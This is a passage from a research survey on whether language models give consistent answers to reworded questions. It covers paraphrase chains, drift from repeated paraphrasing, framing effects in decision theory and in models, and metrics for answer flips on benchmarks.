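A low rate of false links can merge most of a test set into one group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions with ten wordings each, and a program judges whether each pair of the 10,000 texts has the same meaning. It correctly links all ten wordings of each question but wrongly links one in 50,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs that belong to different questions, producing about 1,000 false links. If these fall at random, random graph theory predicts that about 80% of the questions will end up in one connected component. Real errors would cluster among questions on similar topics, so the merged groups would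 probably be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues relied on transitivity to build part of their dataset. If raters had judged a sentence to be a paraphrase of two others, the researchers labelled those two as paraphrases of each other without asking anyone. If it was a paraphrase of only one of them, they labelled the two as non-paraphrases, and if it was a paraphrase of neither, they left the pair out. These rules are safe for an equivalence relation. They are probably fairly safe here too, because the chains have only two links and at least four of five raters had agreed on each link, but they would be much riskier over ten links.

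### How far repeated paraphrasing drifts

Several experiments have built long chains of paraphrases by having a model repeatedly paraphrase its own output. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at how certain a text sounds. In one example, a radiology report lists a lung disease as a possible explanation of a finding, but a model's paraphrase simply attributes the finding to the disease. They ran five models for up to five rounds, and a language-model judge compared the certainty of each result with that of the original.

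Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain barely changed, so the changes accumulated toward greater certainty. For sentences reporting scientific findings, however, nearly all of the change came in the first round.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained words such as "suggests", which gives a paraphraser more hedges to drop. People also disagreed considerably about which of two texts sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), although the judge tracked the average human verdict better than a typical annotator did. Larger models were not clearly better in a single round. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of radiology sentences and Haiku changed 29%.

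Other chains of paraphrases drift very little. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o paraphrase texts repeatedly for 15 rounds. The texts settled into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Similarity to the original, measured with embeddings, dropped in the first round and then mostly held steady. But embeddings can miss important changes in meaning. In one chain, the original paragraph called Australia "the best country in the world", and by the fourth round the paraphrase called it "one of the most exceptional places in the world". Only the original implies that the writer ranks Australia above New Zealand.

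Whether a chain starts repeating itself depends heavily on how the model picks its words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that chains soon repeated themselves when the model always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, between 66% and 76% of GPT-4o-mini's chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds. New sentences don't necessarily have new meanings. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", one small model spent 50 rounds switching between "begin" and "start". Another kept adding detail, although the prompt told it to preserve the meaning. By round 50, its output described the prologue as providing background information and a foundation that "enables subsequent events to unfold in a logical and coherent way", none of which was in the original sentence.

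In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of facts by having small models rephrase 30 news articles up to 100 times. A stronger model checked the statements in each version against the original. Accuracy fell throughout, with no clear sign of levelling off. In a related experiment, a model repeatedly translated texts into another language and back. After 100 rounds through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined because his load had wrecked a car had become a story about a car that received compensation. With French and a temperature close to 0, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

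Newer models also accumulate errors when they edit a document repeatedly, according to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, deletions accounted for only 22–27% of the damage, and most of the rest was altered content. Alterations are the greater worry for invariance because they can reverse an answer that a deletion would only remove.

These experiments show that steps a model produces as paraphrases can connect texts with different meanings. A chain that settles down proves much less, because it follows one path, usually through the model's most probable wordings, whereas R contains every acceptable rewording of every text along the way. A component can be very large even if a particular model's chains stay within a small part of it.

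### Evidence of over-invariance

Models also give the same answer to texts that need different ones. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *PAWS* by training BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases using pairs of questions from the website Quora. BERT scored over 90% on other Quora pairs but only 33% on *PAWS* pairs built from the same source. For example, it classified "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as paraphrases. The training data had encouraged this error, since 80% of the Quora pairs with identical words in a different order really were paraphrases. Adding 12,000 *PAWS* pairs to the training data raised the score to 85%.

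Current language models can usually tell such pairs apart when they process both sentences together, but embedding models are much less reliable. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested both on pairs from a multilingual version of *PAWS*, chosen so that word overlap was the same for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. It reported AUC, the probability that a method scores a random paraphrase pair above a random non-paraphrase pair (guessing gives 0.5). Standard embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.70. A simple classifier applied to the internal state of a language model that had processed both sentences together scored between 0.90 and 0.96 for most of the recent models.

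A similarity cutoff can therefore fail without any chain of paraphrases. A cutoff loose enough to accept most of the paraphrases in this set will also accept many pairs that belong in D. Deng trained embedding models to reach 0.87–0.93 on these pairs, but they then did worse on Quora questions than before. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases where a text's embedding is closer to a distractor with similar words than to a true paraphrase.

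Recognising a difference between two texts is easier for a model than responding to it when only one of them is in the prompt. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 well-known programming exercises, each with a pivotal word changed, such as "max" to "min". They ran the models' code on the tests for the original exercises. A correct solution to the edited exercise should fail those tests, but only 54% of the programs did. The rest had presumably solved the original problem.

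This figure is hard to interpret. The models had failed some of the exercises before the edit, so a failure didn't always mean that a model had responded to the new word. On the other hand, the prompt still contained the original function name. If the name contains "max" and the description has "min", a programmer might reasonably suspect a typo in the description. Hiding the name reduced the median pass rate on the old tests from 46% to 34%, which suggests that the name explains only part of the effect. The models were GPT-4.1 and others from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

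*MATH-Perturb* (2025) found something similar in mathematics. It rewrote 279 difficult problems so that the usual method no longer worked, and every model's performance fell. Many of the errors came from models using a memorised technique without checking whether it still applied.

A contrast set tests for over-invariance with pairs of items that differ slightly but need different answers. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether misogyny detectors for mixed Hindi and English text can distinguish a writer who uses an abusive phrase from one who quotes or condemns it. A detector that gives both items in every pair the same label gets 50% accuracy but scores zero on pair consistency, which counts a pair only if both labels are right. A frontier model labelled all 416 items correctly, so over-invariance on simple pairs of this kind is avoidable. The researchers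 don't conclude that language models have solved misogyny detection.

### Possible repairs

A tester can stop the requirement from spreading by limiting the number of rewording steps it covers. The tester picks some original questions and requires the model to treat each one like its direct rewordings, which is roughly what benchmarks already do. More generally, the requirement could cover every text within k steps of an original. Two originals that need different answers must then be more than 2k steps apart, because otherwise some text could lie within k steps of both and force their answers to agree. However, this approach gives the originals a special status. A user's question may not be near any of them, and if every text counts as an original, the requirement spreads along the whole chain again, even with k = 1.

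Another repair is to let the answer change a little at each step. Suppose the user asks what share of delegates backed the motion, and sensible estimates are 20% for "some" and 100% for "all". The chain's five steps must change the estimate by 80 percentage points in total, so at least one step must change it by 16 points or more. A model can therefore meet a specification that allows 20 points per step, but not one that allows only 10. In general, if each step may change the output by at most ε, two texts whose outputs must differ by δ have to be at least δ/ε steps apart.

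This suits numbers and probabilities, and a later section examines it using distances between embeddings. It doesn't help much when the answer is the name of a television network, since nothing is halfway between Showtime and HBO. The model's probabilities can shift gradually from one to the other, but under deterministic decoding the printed answer still switches abruptly when HBO becomes more probable.

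The remaining option is to fix a partition, deciding in advance which texts belong together. R is then an equivalence relation, so chaining paraphrases adds no new pairs to it. Formal languages can supply such a partition where the meaning of a wording can be checked. For ordinary language, someone has to draw the boundaries, and the right place depends on the question. The boundary falls between "many" and "most" if the question is whether more than half of the delegates backed the motion, but between "nearly all" and "all" if the question is whether every delegate did.

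Exact invariance over a fixed partition seems the best of these repairs for questions with definite answers, because it covers every pair within a class and never merges two classes. But some questions have no natural boundary. If a user asks whether the motion had broad support, "some" probably calls for a no and "nearly all" for a yes, while "many" could support either answer. The tester can leave "many" out of both R and D, much as Zhang and colleagues set aside pairs on which their raters split three to two. The model may then give either answer for "many" but must still give different answers for "some" and "nearly all".

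## Should equivalent wordings always get the same answer?

Partitioning texts into classes of equivalent wordings does not explain why texts in the same class should get the same answer. Decision theorists have argued about a version of that question since the 1980s. Under their principle of description invariance, a person's choice should not change when the same options are described in an equivalent way.

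The standard test comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Experts expect a disease to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes. Some participants read that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will.

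Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so both groups face the same choice. Yet most people in the first group prefer the certain outcome, and most in the second prefer the gamble. Psychologists call this a framing effect. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the experiment with over 2,000 people, who rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the certain outcome) to 6 (strongly for the gamble). The average was 2.85 for the wording about lives saved and 3.84 for the wording about deaths.

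### The case for invariance

The officials presumably care about who lives and who dies, and both descriptions give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In standard theories of rational choice, preferences depend only on outcomes and probabilities, so these theories satisfy invariance automatically. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), treated invariance as a condition that any theory of rational choice must meet.

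Invariance also lets a researcher detect mistakes without knowing the right answer, as in metamorphic testing. If one programme is better than the other, someone who picks differently under the two descriptions must have picked the worse one at least once.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Suppose one doctor says that 85% of patients survive for five years after a treatment, and another says that 15% die within five years. Each statement entails the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that this isn't enough to require the same response. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, which means that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's preference for one wording. The argument has four steps:

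1. A patient doesn't receive a bare fact. The patient learns that the doctor said "85% survive", which is not equivalent to the doctor having said "15% die".
2. Doctors don't choose their words at random. Suppose they mention survival 80% of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one, and 50% of the time when it is worse.
3. The wording is then evidence. If the patient started out thinking both cases equally likely, hearing about survival raises the probability that the treatment is better to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Hearing about deaths lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.
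4. How a treatment compares with the alternatives matters to whether a patient should accept it, so the patient can reasonably respond differently to the two descriptions.

These percentages are invented, but the reasoning works whenever a relevant condition makes one wording more likely.

Experiments suggest that speakers do choose their words in this way. *Framing Effects and Rationality*, a later chapter by Sher and McKenzie, describes one in which participants rolled a die six times and reported how often a colour came up. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. The researchers had loaded the dice, so both groups often got results that would be unlikely with a fair die. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of those with one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five. People tended to mention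 the colour that had come up more often than they had reason to expect. In another experiment, participants were more likely to report a research team's successes rather than its failures if they had read that the team was impressive, although its success rate was the same either way.

Listeners pick up on this. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups ended up half full, but participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

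*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews a basketball study that connects these inferences to framing effects. People value a player more when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". They also infer from "made" that typical players do worse. The researchers then showed other participants the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with one of these guesses about typical players. The guesses alone were enough to reproduce the framing effect. The effect was also much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, though the same people showed the usual effect in a medical scenario.

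None of this settles the disease problem, where both programmes are described in the same terms. The objection holds there only if there is a reason why describing outcomes as deaths would recommend the gamble in particular. Sher and McKenzie ran a small study in which participants stated a preference and then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, unlike the original experiment. McKenzie and colleagues still think it is unproven that this kind of information is relevant to the disease problem.

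### When neither option is best

McKenzie and colleagues' second objection, which covers the disease problem better, is that inferring a mistake from two different choices assumes that one option is best. Decision theorists usually derive this assumption from the completeness axiom, under which any two options are either exactly equal or one is better. Exact ties are rare because the smallest improvement to one option breaks them.

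Real preferences are often incomplete. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying stops being worthwhile. At $15, neither buying the hat nor leaving it is a mistake. Lowering the price to $14 would improve the offer, but not buying it still wouldn't be a mistake, so the two options weren't tied at $15.

Values can also conflict. An official may want to guarantee that some people survive and also to give everyone a chance, but have no rule for weighing these aims. If neither programme is better by the official's own values, it isn't a mistake to choose the certain one after reading about lives saved, or the gamble after reading about deaths. Comparing answers to equivalent wordings is an easy way to detect mistakes, but it fails in such cases because the answers can differ without either being wrong.

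### Recognising that two descriptions match

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, keeps the principle but adds conditions about what the chooser knows. In one of her examples, a student admires Cicero's speeches but not Tully's without being incoherent, because the student doesn't know that both names belong to the same man. A shopper who has tried on a yellow dress has no such excuse if she rates its fit more highly when someone calls it "the Givenchy one", since the brand tells her nothing more about the fit.

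Fisher's final version permits different evaluations if the chooser doesn't know that two descriptions refer to the same thing, or doesn't know that the surrounding context is the same. In both cases, the difference the chooser thinks possible must be one that would justify a different evaluation.

What people know also depends on how they interpret the words. If someone takes "made 40% of shots" to mean at least 40%, and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60%, the first player could be better than the second.

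Fisher's distinction separates two faults in a language model. A model that praises Cicero and criticises Tully may be incoherent, or it may not have learned that they are the same man. Users would want either fault fixed, but fixing the second means teaching the model a fact. A tester can tell which fault it has by asking it who Tully was.

### How defenders reply

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that two descriptions present the same problem if the person choosing would say so after considering both. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported that people who were shown that their choices conflicted were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent.

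McKenzie and colleagues object that this report came without figures. They cite an earlier study in which between 47% and 69% of the people who showed a framing effect on the disease problem thought both versions should be treated the same. In their own experiment, 71% of participants chose the certain programme when reading about lives saved and 55% when reading about deaths. Those who changed their choice tended to find the change reasonable, and arguments for and against invariance hardly affected anyone's opinion. However, they analysed only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and they acknowledge that another study, using a different approach, got rather different results. Fisher doubts the method because people may interpret a description differently when they see it next to the other one.

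Another reply is that choices can be acceptable separately but leave someone worse off together. Suppose someone can take £95 for certain or an even chance of £200, and must also either lose £100 for certain or take an even chance of losing £200. People who avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses will take the £95 and gamble on the loss, which gives them an even chance of being £95 up or £105 down. The opposite choices would give them an even chance of being £100 up or £100 down, which is £5 better whether they win or lose.

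Kahneman and Tversky observed this pattern in an experiment. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it shows an error, but doubt that such precisely matched choices come up often in ordinary life. Even if such choices are rare, the losses from inconsistent advice could add up when a language model advises one company on thousands of decisions.

### Framing effects in language models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models on the disease problem and similar scenarios about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They worded each scenario both in terms of gains and in terms of losses. When given no further information, the models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording.

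The models could also read up to four cards with more facts about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble, so GPT-4.1's gap may have shrunk partly because the certain option became more attractive under either wording.

All six models answered without a separate reasoning step, which seems to matter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles for money. Whether the text described gains or losses had almost no effect on models trained to reason step by step, but it affected ordinary conversational models more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference. *An analysis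 of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the framing effect disappeared in GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 when the problem was purely mathematical, and both models called the options equivalent every time.

Reasoning helps less when a model gives advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, education and law. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success ("60% chance of success") and the other gave the chance of failure ("40% chance of not succeeding"). The models had to recommend for or against the action, or answer "uncertain". Their recommendations differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases overall, and in 33.4% for GPT-5. Only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the text mentioned failure.

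Random variation between runs explains little of this. In a smaller test with three models, repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation about 7% of the time, while switching the wording between success and failure changed it about 34% of the time.

It is less clear whether these changes are mistakes. A model can calculate which gamble pays more on average, but whether a 60% chance of success justifies a treatment depends on the patient's values and alternatives. Zhang, Cui and colleagues concede that most of their scenarios don't specify these and that some variation may be justified. A person who mentions failure may also know that failure is unusually common. In the benchmark, the researchers assigned the wording, so it revealed nothing about anyone's situation, but the models weren't given that information.

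Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced answer changes from 34% to 6.7%. This fits the idea that the models were inferring something from which probability the speaker chose to state, because stating both removes that choice. But the same drop would happen if the models simply reacted to pleasant and unpleasant words, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe as a common explanation of framing effects in people.

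In the other, more revealing attempt, the researchers told the models to work out both probabilities and base their recommendation on those, yet 22.8% of recommendations still changed. A model that followed this instruction would have ignored any hint in the wording, so such hints can't easily justify the remaining changes. Gaps in the patient's preferences might justify them, but a model could then answer "uncertain" to both versions and explain what the decision depends on.

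A framing effect may also be specific to one text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on two versions of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the original version, wording the choice in terms of losses raised the probability the model assigned to the gamble by 34 points on average. In an edited version, the same change in wording lowered it by about 11 points. This looks more like a learned response to a well-known problem than a consistent inference about speakers.

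### When the wording is evidence about the person asking

Users also reveal things about themselves in ways other than mentioning failure. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that listeners judge a speaker's competence and knowledge by comparing the speaker's words with others they could have chosen. A model trained to predict text has probably learned many such patterns, and it is sometimes right to use them.

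A user who writes "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack" may only want a more technical reply, but some differences in wording should also change the facts in the reply. "Whom do I ring if my flat is on fire?" suggests a British user, who needs 999, while "Who do I call if my apartment is on fire?" suggests an American, who needs 911. A model trained to give both questions the same answer would give one of these users the wrong number unless it included both.

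A question can also reveal a false belief. Someone who asks "Why did Homeland premiere on HBO?" needs a correction, unlike someone who asks "Which network did Homeland premiere on?", but both should learn that it was Showtime. *FramingQA* (2026) found that nine models often gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question's assumptions changed, even when their average accuracy was high.

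A patient who can't wait until Monday may need a different treatment from one who can, but urgent wording doesn't make a treatment more effective. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which wording that stressed time pressure changed 83.6% of the decisions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers concluded that the model gave urgency too much weight regardless of clinical merit.

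Wording can be good evidence about a person and still be irrelevant to the question. For example, we can learn a lot about a user's politics from a politically slanted premise, but very little about whether a policy works. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put such premises into questions and measured the stance of the replies on a five-point scale. Mistral Large's written replies differed by 2.21 points depending on which side the premise favoured.

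Neither objection to invariance applies to an arithmetic result or a historical date, because there is one right answer and it doesn't depend on the user. It is plainly a fault if the wording changes a model's answer to such a question. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found this fault when it tested models on simple numerical comparisons, where the correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal". The wording of the question pushed the models' answers in a particular direction.

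In doubtful cases, a tester can state the information that one wording may have implied in both prompts. If the tester adds "I live in London" to both questions about the fire and the model then gives 999 each time, the earlier difference probably came from a reasonable guess about the user's country. If the answers still differ, a guess about the country can't explain the remaining difference.

### An input relation for a task and its speakers

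The input relation R therefore has to depend on the speaker as well as the task, since two wordings may be equivalent from one person but not from another. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which listeners normally assume that a speaker added an adjective for a reason, such as to distinguish one object from another. The researchers could no longer detect this inference when the speaker had been using too many or too few adjectives and calling objects by the wrong names. Similarly, someone writing in a second language may use "apartment" because it's the only word they know, rather than because they are American.

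For a task t and a group of speakers s, information equivalence suggests this definition:

R holds between x and x′ if they are logically equivalent and P(C | x) = P(C | x′), meaning that C is equally likely given either wording, for every fact C about the speaker or their situation that affects the right answer to t.

Here P(C | x) is the probability that C is true when a member of s writes x. For a fixed t and s, this R is an equivalence relation, because logical equivalence and equality of probabilities are both transitive. Chains of paraphrases therefore can't connect texts that need different answers. But the probabilities will rarely be exactly equal, since almost any two wordings appeal to slightly different people. If the tester accepts small differences, R becomes a tolerance relation again, and chains can once more connect texts that need different answers.

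A tester can avoid this by deciding in advance which facts C may affect the answer and stating them in the prompt. For a question about a date, there may be no such facts, so the wordings only need to be logically equivalent. For the emergency number, C includes the user's country. C also has to exclude facts that a model could infer but shouldn't use. For example, a loan applicant's dialect may be evidence of their ethnicity, but a lender that wants equal treatment has to require the same decision whatever the dialect.

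## How often do models change their answers when a question is reworded?

Most measurements of how often rewording changes a model's answer use arithmetic problems and factual questions, where two conflicting answers can't both be right.

ParaRel, the 2021 dataset behind the Homeland example, has 328 hand-written phrasings for 38 kinds of fact. Models of the time often completed two phrasings of the same fact differently, and they were much less consistent on some kinds of fact than on others. ParaNLU, which Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger published in 2024, consists of short reasoning problems that people reworded. It measures consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. Later studies use several other measures, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

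### What the percentages count

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports how Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, answered one counting task under five wordings of the instruction. The correct count was 10. The model answered 14 to the original wording, 8 to two others and 10 to the remaining two. The table applies the common measures to these five answers.

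| Measure | What it records | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings that get the right answer | 40% |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer | 2 of 10 pairs, 20% |
| Mode share | Share of wordings that get the most common answer | 40% |
| Mismatch | Whether the original wording's answer differs from the most common one | Yes |
| More than one answer | Whether any two wordings get different answers | Yes |
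| Right on all wordings | Whether every wording gets the right answer | No |
| Right on any wording | Whether at least one wording gets the right answer | Yes |

Here 8 and 10 tie for the most common answer, but 14 is a mismatch whichever one is used. Each of the last four measures gives a yes or no for a single question, so researchers report the share of questions that get a yes.

Pairwise agreement and mode share don't measure whether the answers are right. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026), a very small model replied to ten wordings of "What is the largest planet?" with Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, for a mode share of 20%. After the researchers compressed the model, its mode share rose to 60%, because it called the sun the largest planet in six of the ten replies.

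The more wordings a tester tries, the less likely a model is to answer all of them correctly, even if its accuracy on each wording stays the same. If a model has a 95% chance of answering any wording correctly, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent, its chance of getting six wordings all right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. For ten wordings, it is about 60%. The chance of getting at least one of six right is almost 100%. A tester using six wordings would therefore find a gap of about 26 points between getting at least one right and getting all of them right, even though the model is 95% accurate on every wording.

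If the model instead fails on the same 5% of questions in every wording, it is right on all wordings for 95% of questions and right on at least one wording for the same 95%. Average accuracy is 95% in both cases. Readers can therefore learn something about stability from the all-wordings figure only if they also know the average accuracy and the number of wordings. The share of questions that get more than one answer also depends on the number of wordings, because an extra wording can raise it but never lower it.

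### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues compared these measures on 13 models, ranging from a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to GPT-4.1. They used four datasets: SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers, many of them obscure), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and MATH-500 (harder math problems).

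GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, following hints such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. The researchers discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then used the language-model judge and entailment classifier described earlier to check that the rest kept the original meaning. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 rewordings per question remained.

They sorted the replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and counted a change of label as a change of answer. Under this rule, switching from "I don't know" to HBO, which is incorrect, counts as a change, but switching from HBO to another wrong network does not. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1, in per cent.

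| Dataset | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Accuracy of majority answer | Mismatch | Right on all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 4.9 | 84.6 |

When questions were reworded, the share of individual answers that changed was much larger than the change in accuracy, because the changed answers largely cancelled out. Across the 13 models and four datasets, average accuracy was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points.

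The clearest case is Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Its majority answers and its answers to the original wording were equally accurate, at 16.9%, but their labels differed on 23.1% of the 385 questions. On 22 questions the label went from right to not right, and on another 22 it went the other way. The remaining 45 mismatches were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. So about half of the mismatches didn't involve losing or gaining a right answer, although a user would still notice the difference between a confident mistake and an admission of ignorance.

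GPT-4.1 on GSM8K shows how much depends on the measure. The majority answer had a different label from the original answer for only 3% of questions. If a tester picks two wordings of a question at random, GPT-4.1 gets one right and the other wrong about 8% of the time. And for 24% of questions, it was right on the original wording but wrong on at least one rewording. All three figures describe the same set of answers. (In their summary table, Faghih and colleagues put the share of GSM8K questions with more than one label at 15%, but it can't be below 24% if their accuracy figures are right. Their detailed tables imply about 26%.)

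GPT-4.1 got 70% of GSM8K problems right on every wording, compared with an accuracy of 94%. If its mistakes had been independent across the nine or ten wordings, it would have got only about 36% of problems right every time, given its average accuracy of 89.7%. Most of its mistakes were therefore concentrated on a minority of problems.

Faulty rewordings probably caused some of the mismatches. When GPT-5 also had to accept each rewording, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rates for the weakest models hardly moved, so faulty rewordings don't explain most of their changed answers.

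Models change their answers most often on questions at the edge of what they know. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions in different wordings and took the majority answer across all of them. Among the questions GPT-4o got right in the original wording, the majority answer was not correct for 32% on SimpleQA, but for only 2% on GSM8K.

Faghih and colleagues interpret a right answer to at least one wording of a question as evidence of latent knowledge, meaning that the model has learned the fact but doesn't always retrieve it. In some cases, counting these answers raised a model's score by 30 percentage points. They argue that lucky guesses are unlikely in free text, since someone guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. Lucky guesses are more likely when there are fewer plausible answers. A model that knows only that Homeland is an American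 television drama might choose among five networks, and ten independent guesses would include the right one 89% of the time. The share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the model knows.

### Multiple-choice tests

Changed answers are easier to count when the model has to pick from a few fixed options. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, counted these changes for 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each question. Across the original and its rewordings, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions on average, but rarely more than two.

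This average includes some models that barely function. Six of the 34 had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they picked the same option every time. A model that does this never changes its answer when a question is reworded. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79).

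Most models also scored lower on reworded questions than on the originals, including 28 of the 34 tested on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But the models' ranking hardly changed, so a benchmark with one wording per question can still show which model is better, even if its scores are too high.

Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of questions that models answered the same way under every wording fell with each wording they added. They took this as evidence that paraphrasing confuses models and that their paraphrases were varied but faithful. However, that share can't rise as wordings are added, so some decline was inevitable if the models changed any answers at all. Paraphrases that changed the meaning would also have produced a decline.

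*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) used more carefully prepared rewordings. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write ten variants of each of 200 medical questions, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or changing active sentences to passive. Entailment classifiers and a clinician then checked the 2,000 variants, and 1,761 passed. The researchers tested 16 small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

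Depending on the model and dataset, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the model's choice, and the model's answers switched between right and wrong at least once on 15% to 37% of questions. A low switching rate isn't always a good sign. The model with the 15% rate got only 29% of the original questions right, so it had few right answers to lose, while the most accurate model on the same dataset had the 37% rate.

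Recasting the question and replacing clinical language with everyday language tended to change models' answers most often. Changing abbreviations and switching to the passive voice did so less often. A model's stated probability for its chosen option was a poor predictor of which models would change their answers, since it often stayed about the same when the answer changed.

Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, which made some of them less stable. When Llama 3.1 8B was run at full precision instead, the share of rewordings that changed its choice fell from 7% to 3% in one dataset, and the share of questions that switched between right and wrong fell from 20% to 12%. A hospital that runs a compressed model to save money can't assume it is as stable as the original.

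### Flips that are only changes of format

A harmless change of format can cause a scoring method to record a wrong answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and treats the most probable one as the answer, without reading the model's reply. If the instructions lead the model to start its reply with something other than an option, those probabilities are a poor guide to what it would have answered.

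The researchers wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each test without changing the questions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language-model judge read the model's replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across instructions, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

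The scoring method clearly caused most of those swings in accuracy. But individual answers can switch between right and wrong while overall accuracy stays steady, and the researchers' own check with human annotators suggests that this happened. The annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right all 12 times or wrong all 12 times. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but it also means that the answers to the other 27% switched between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

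Rewording the answer options can also change a model's answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on easy science questions with reworded options. The rewording turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. About a tenth of the answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. In one ecology question, the model gave "parasitism" a much higher probability than "parasite-host", which was enough to change its choice. The model may have had the same knowledge of the relationship in both cases and favored one term only because it was the more natural wording.

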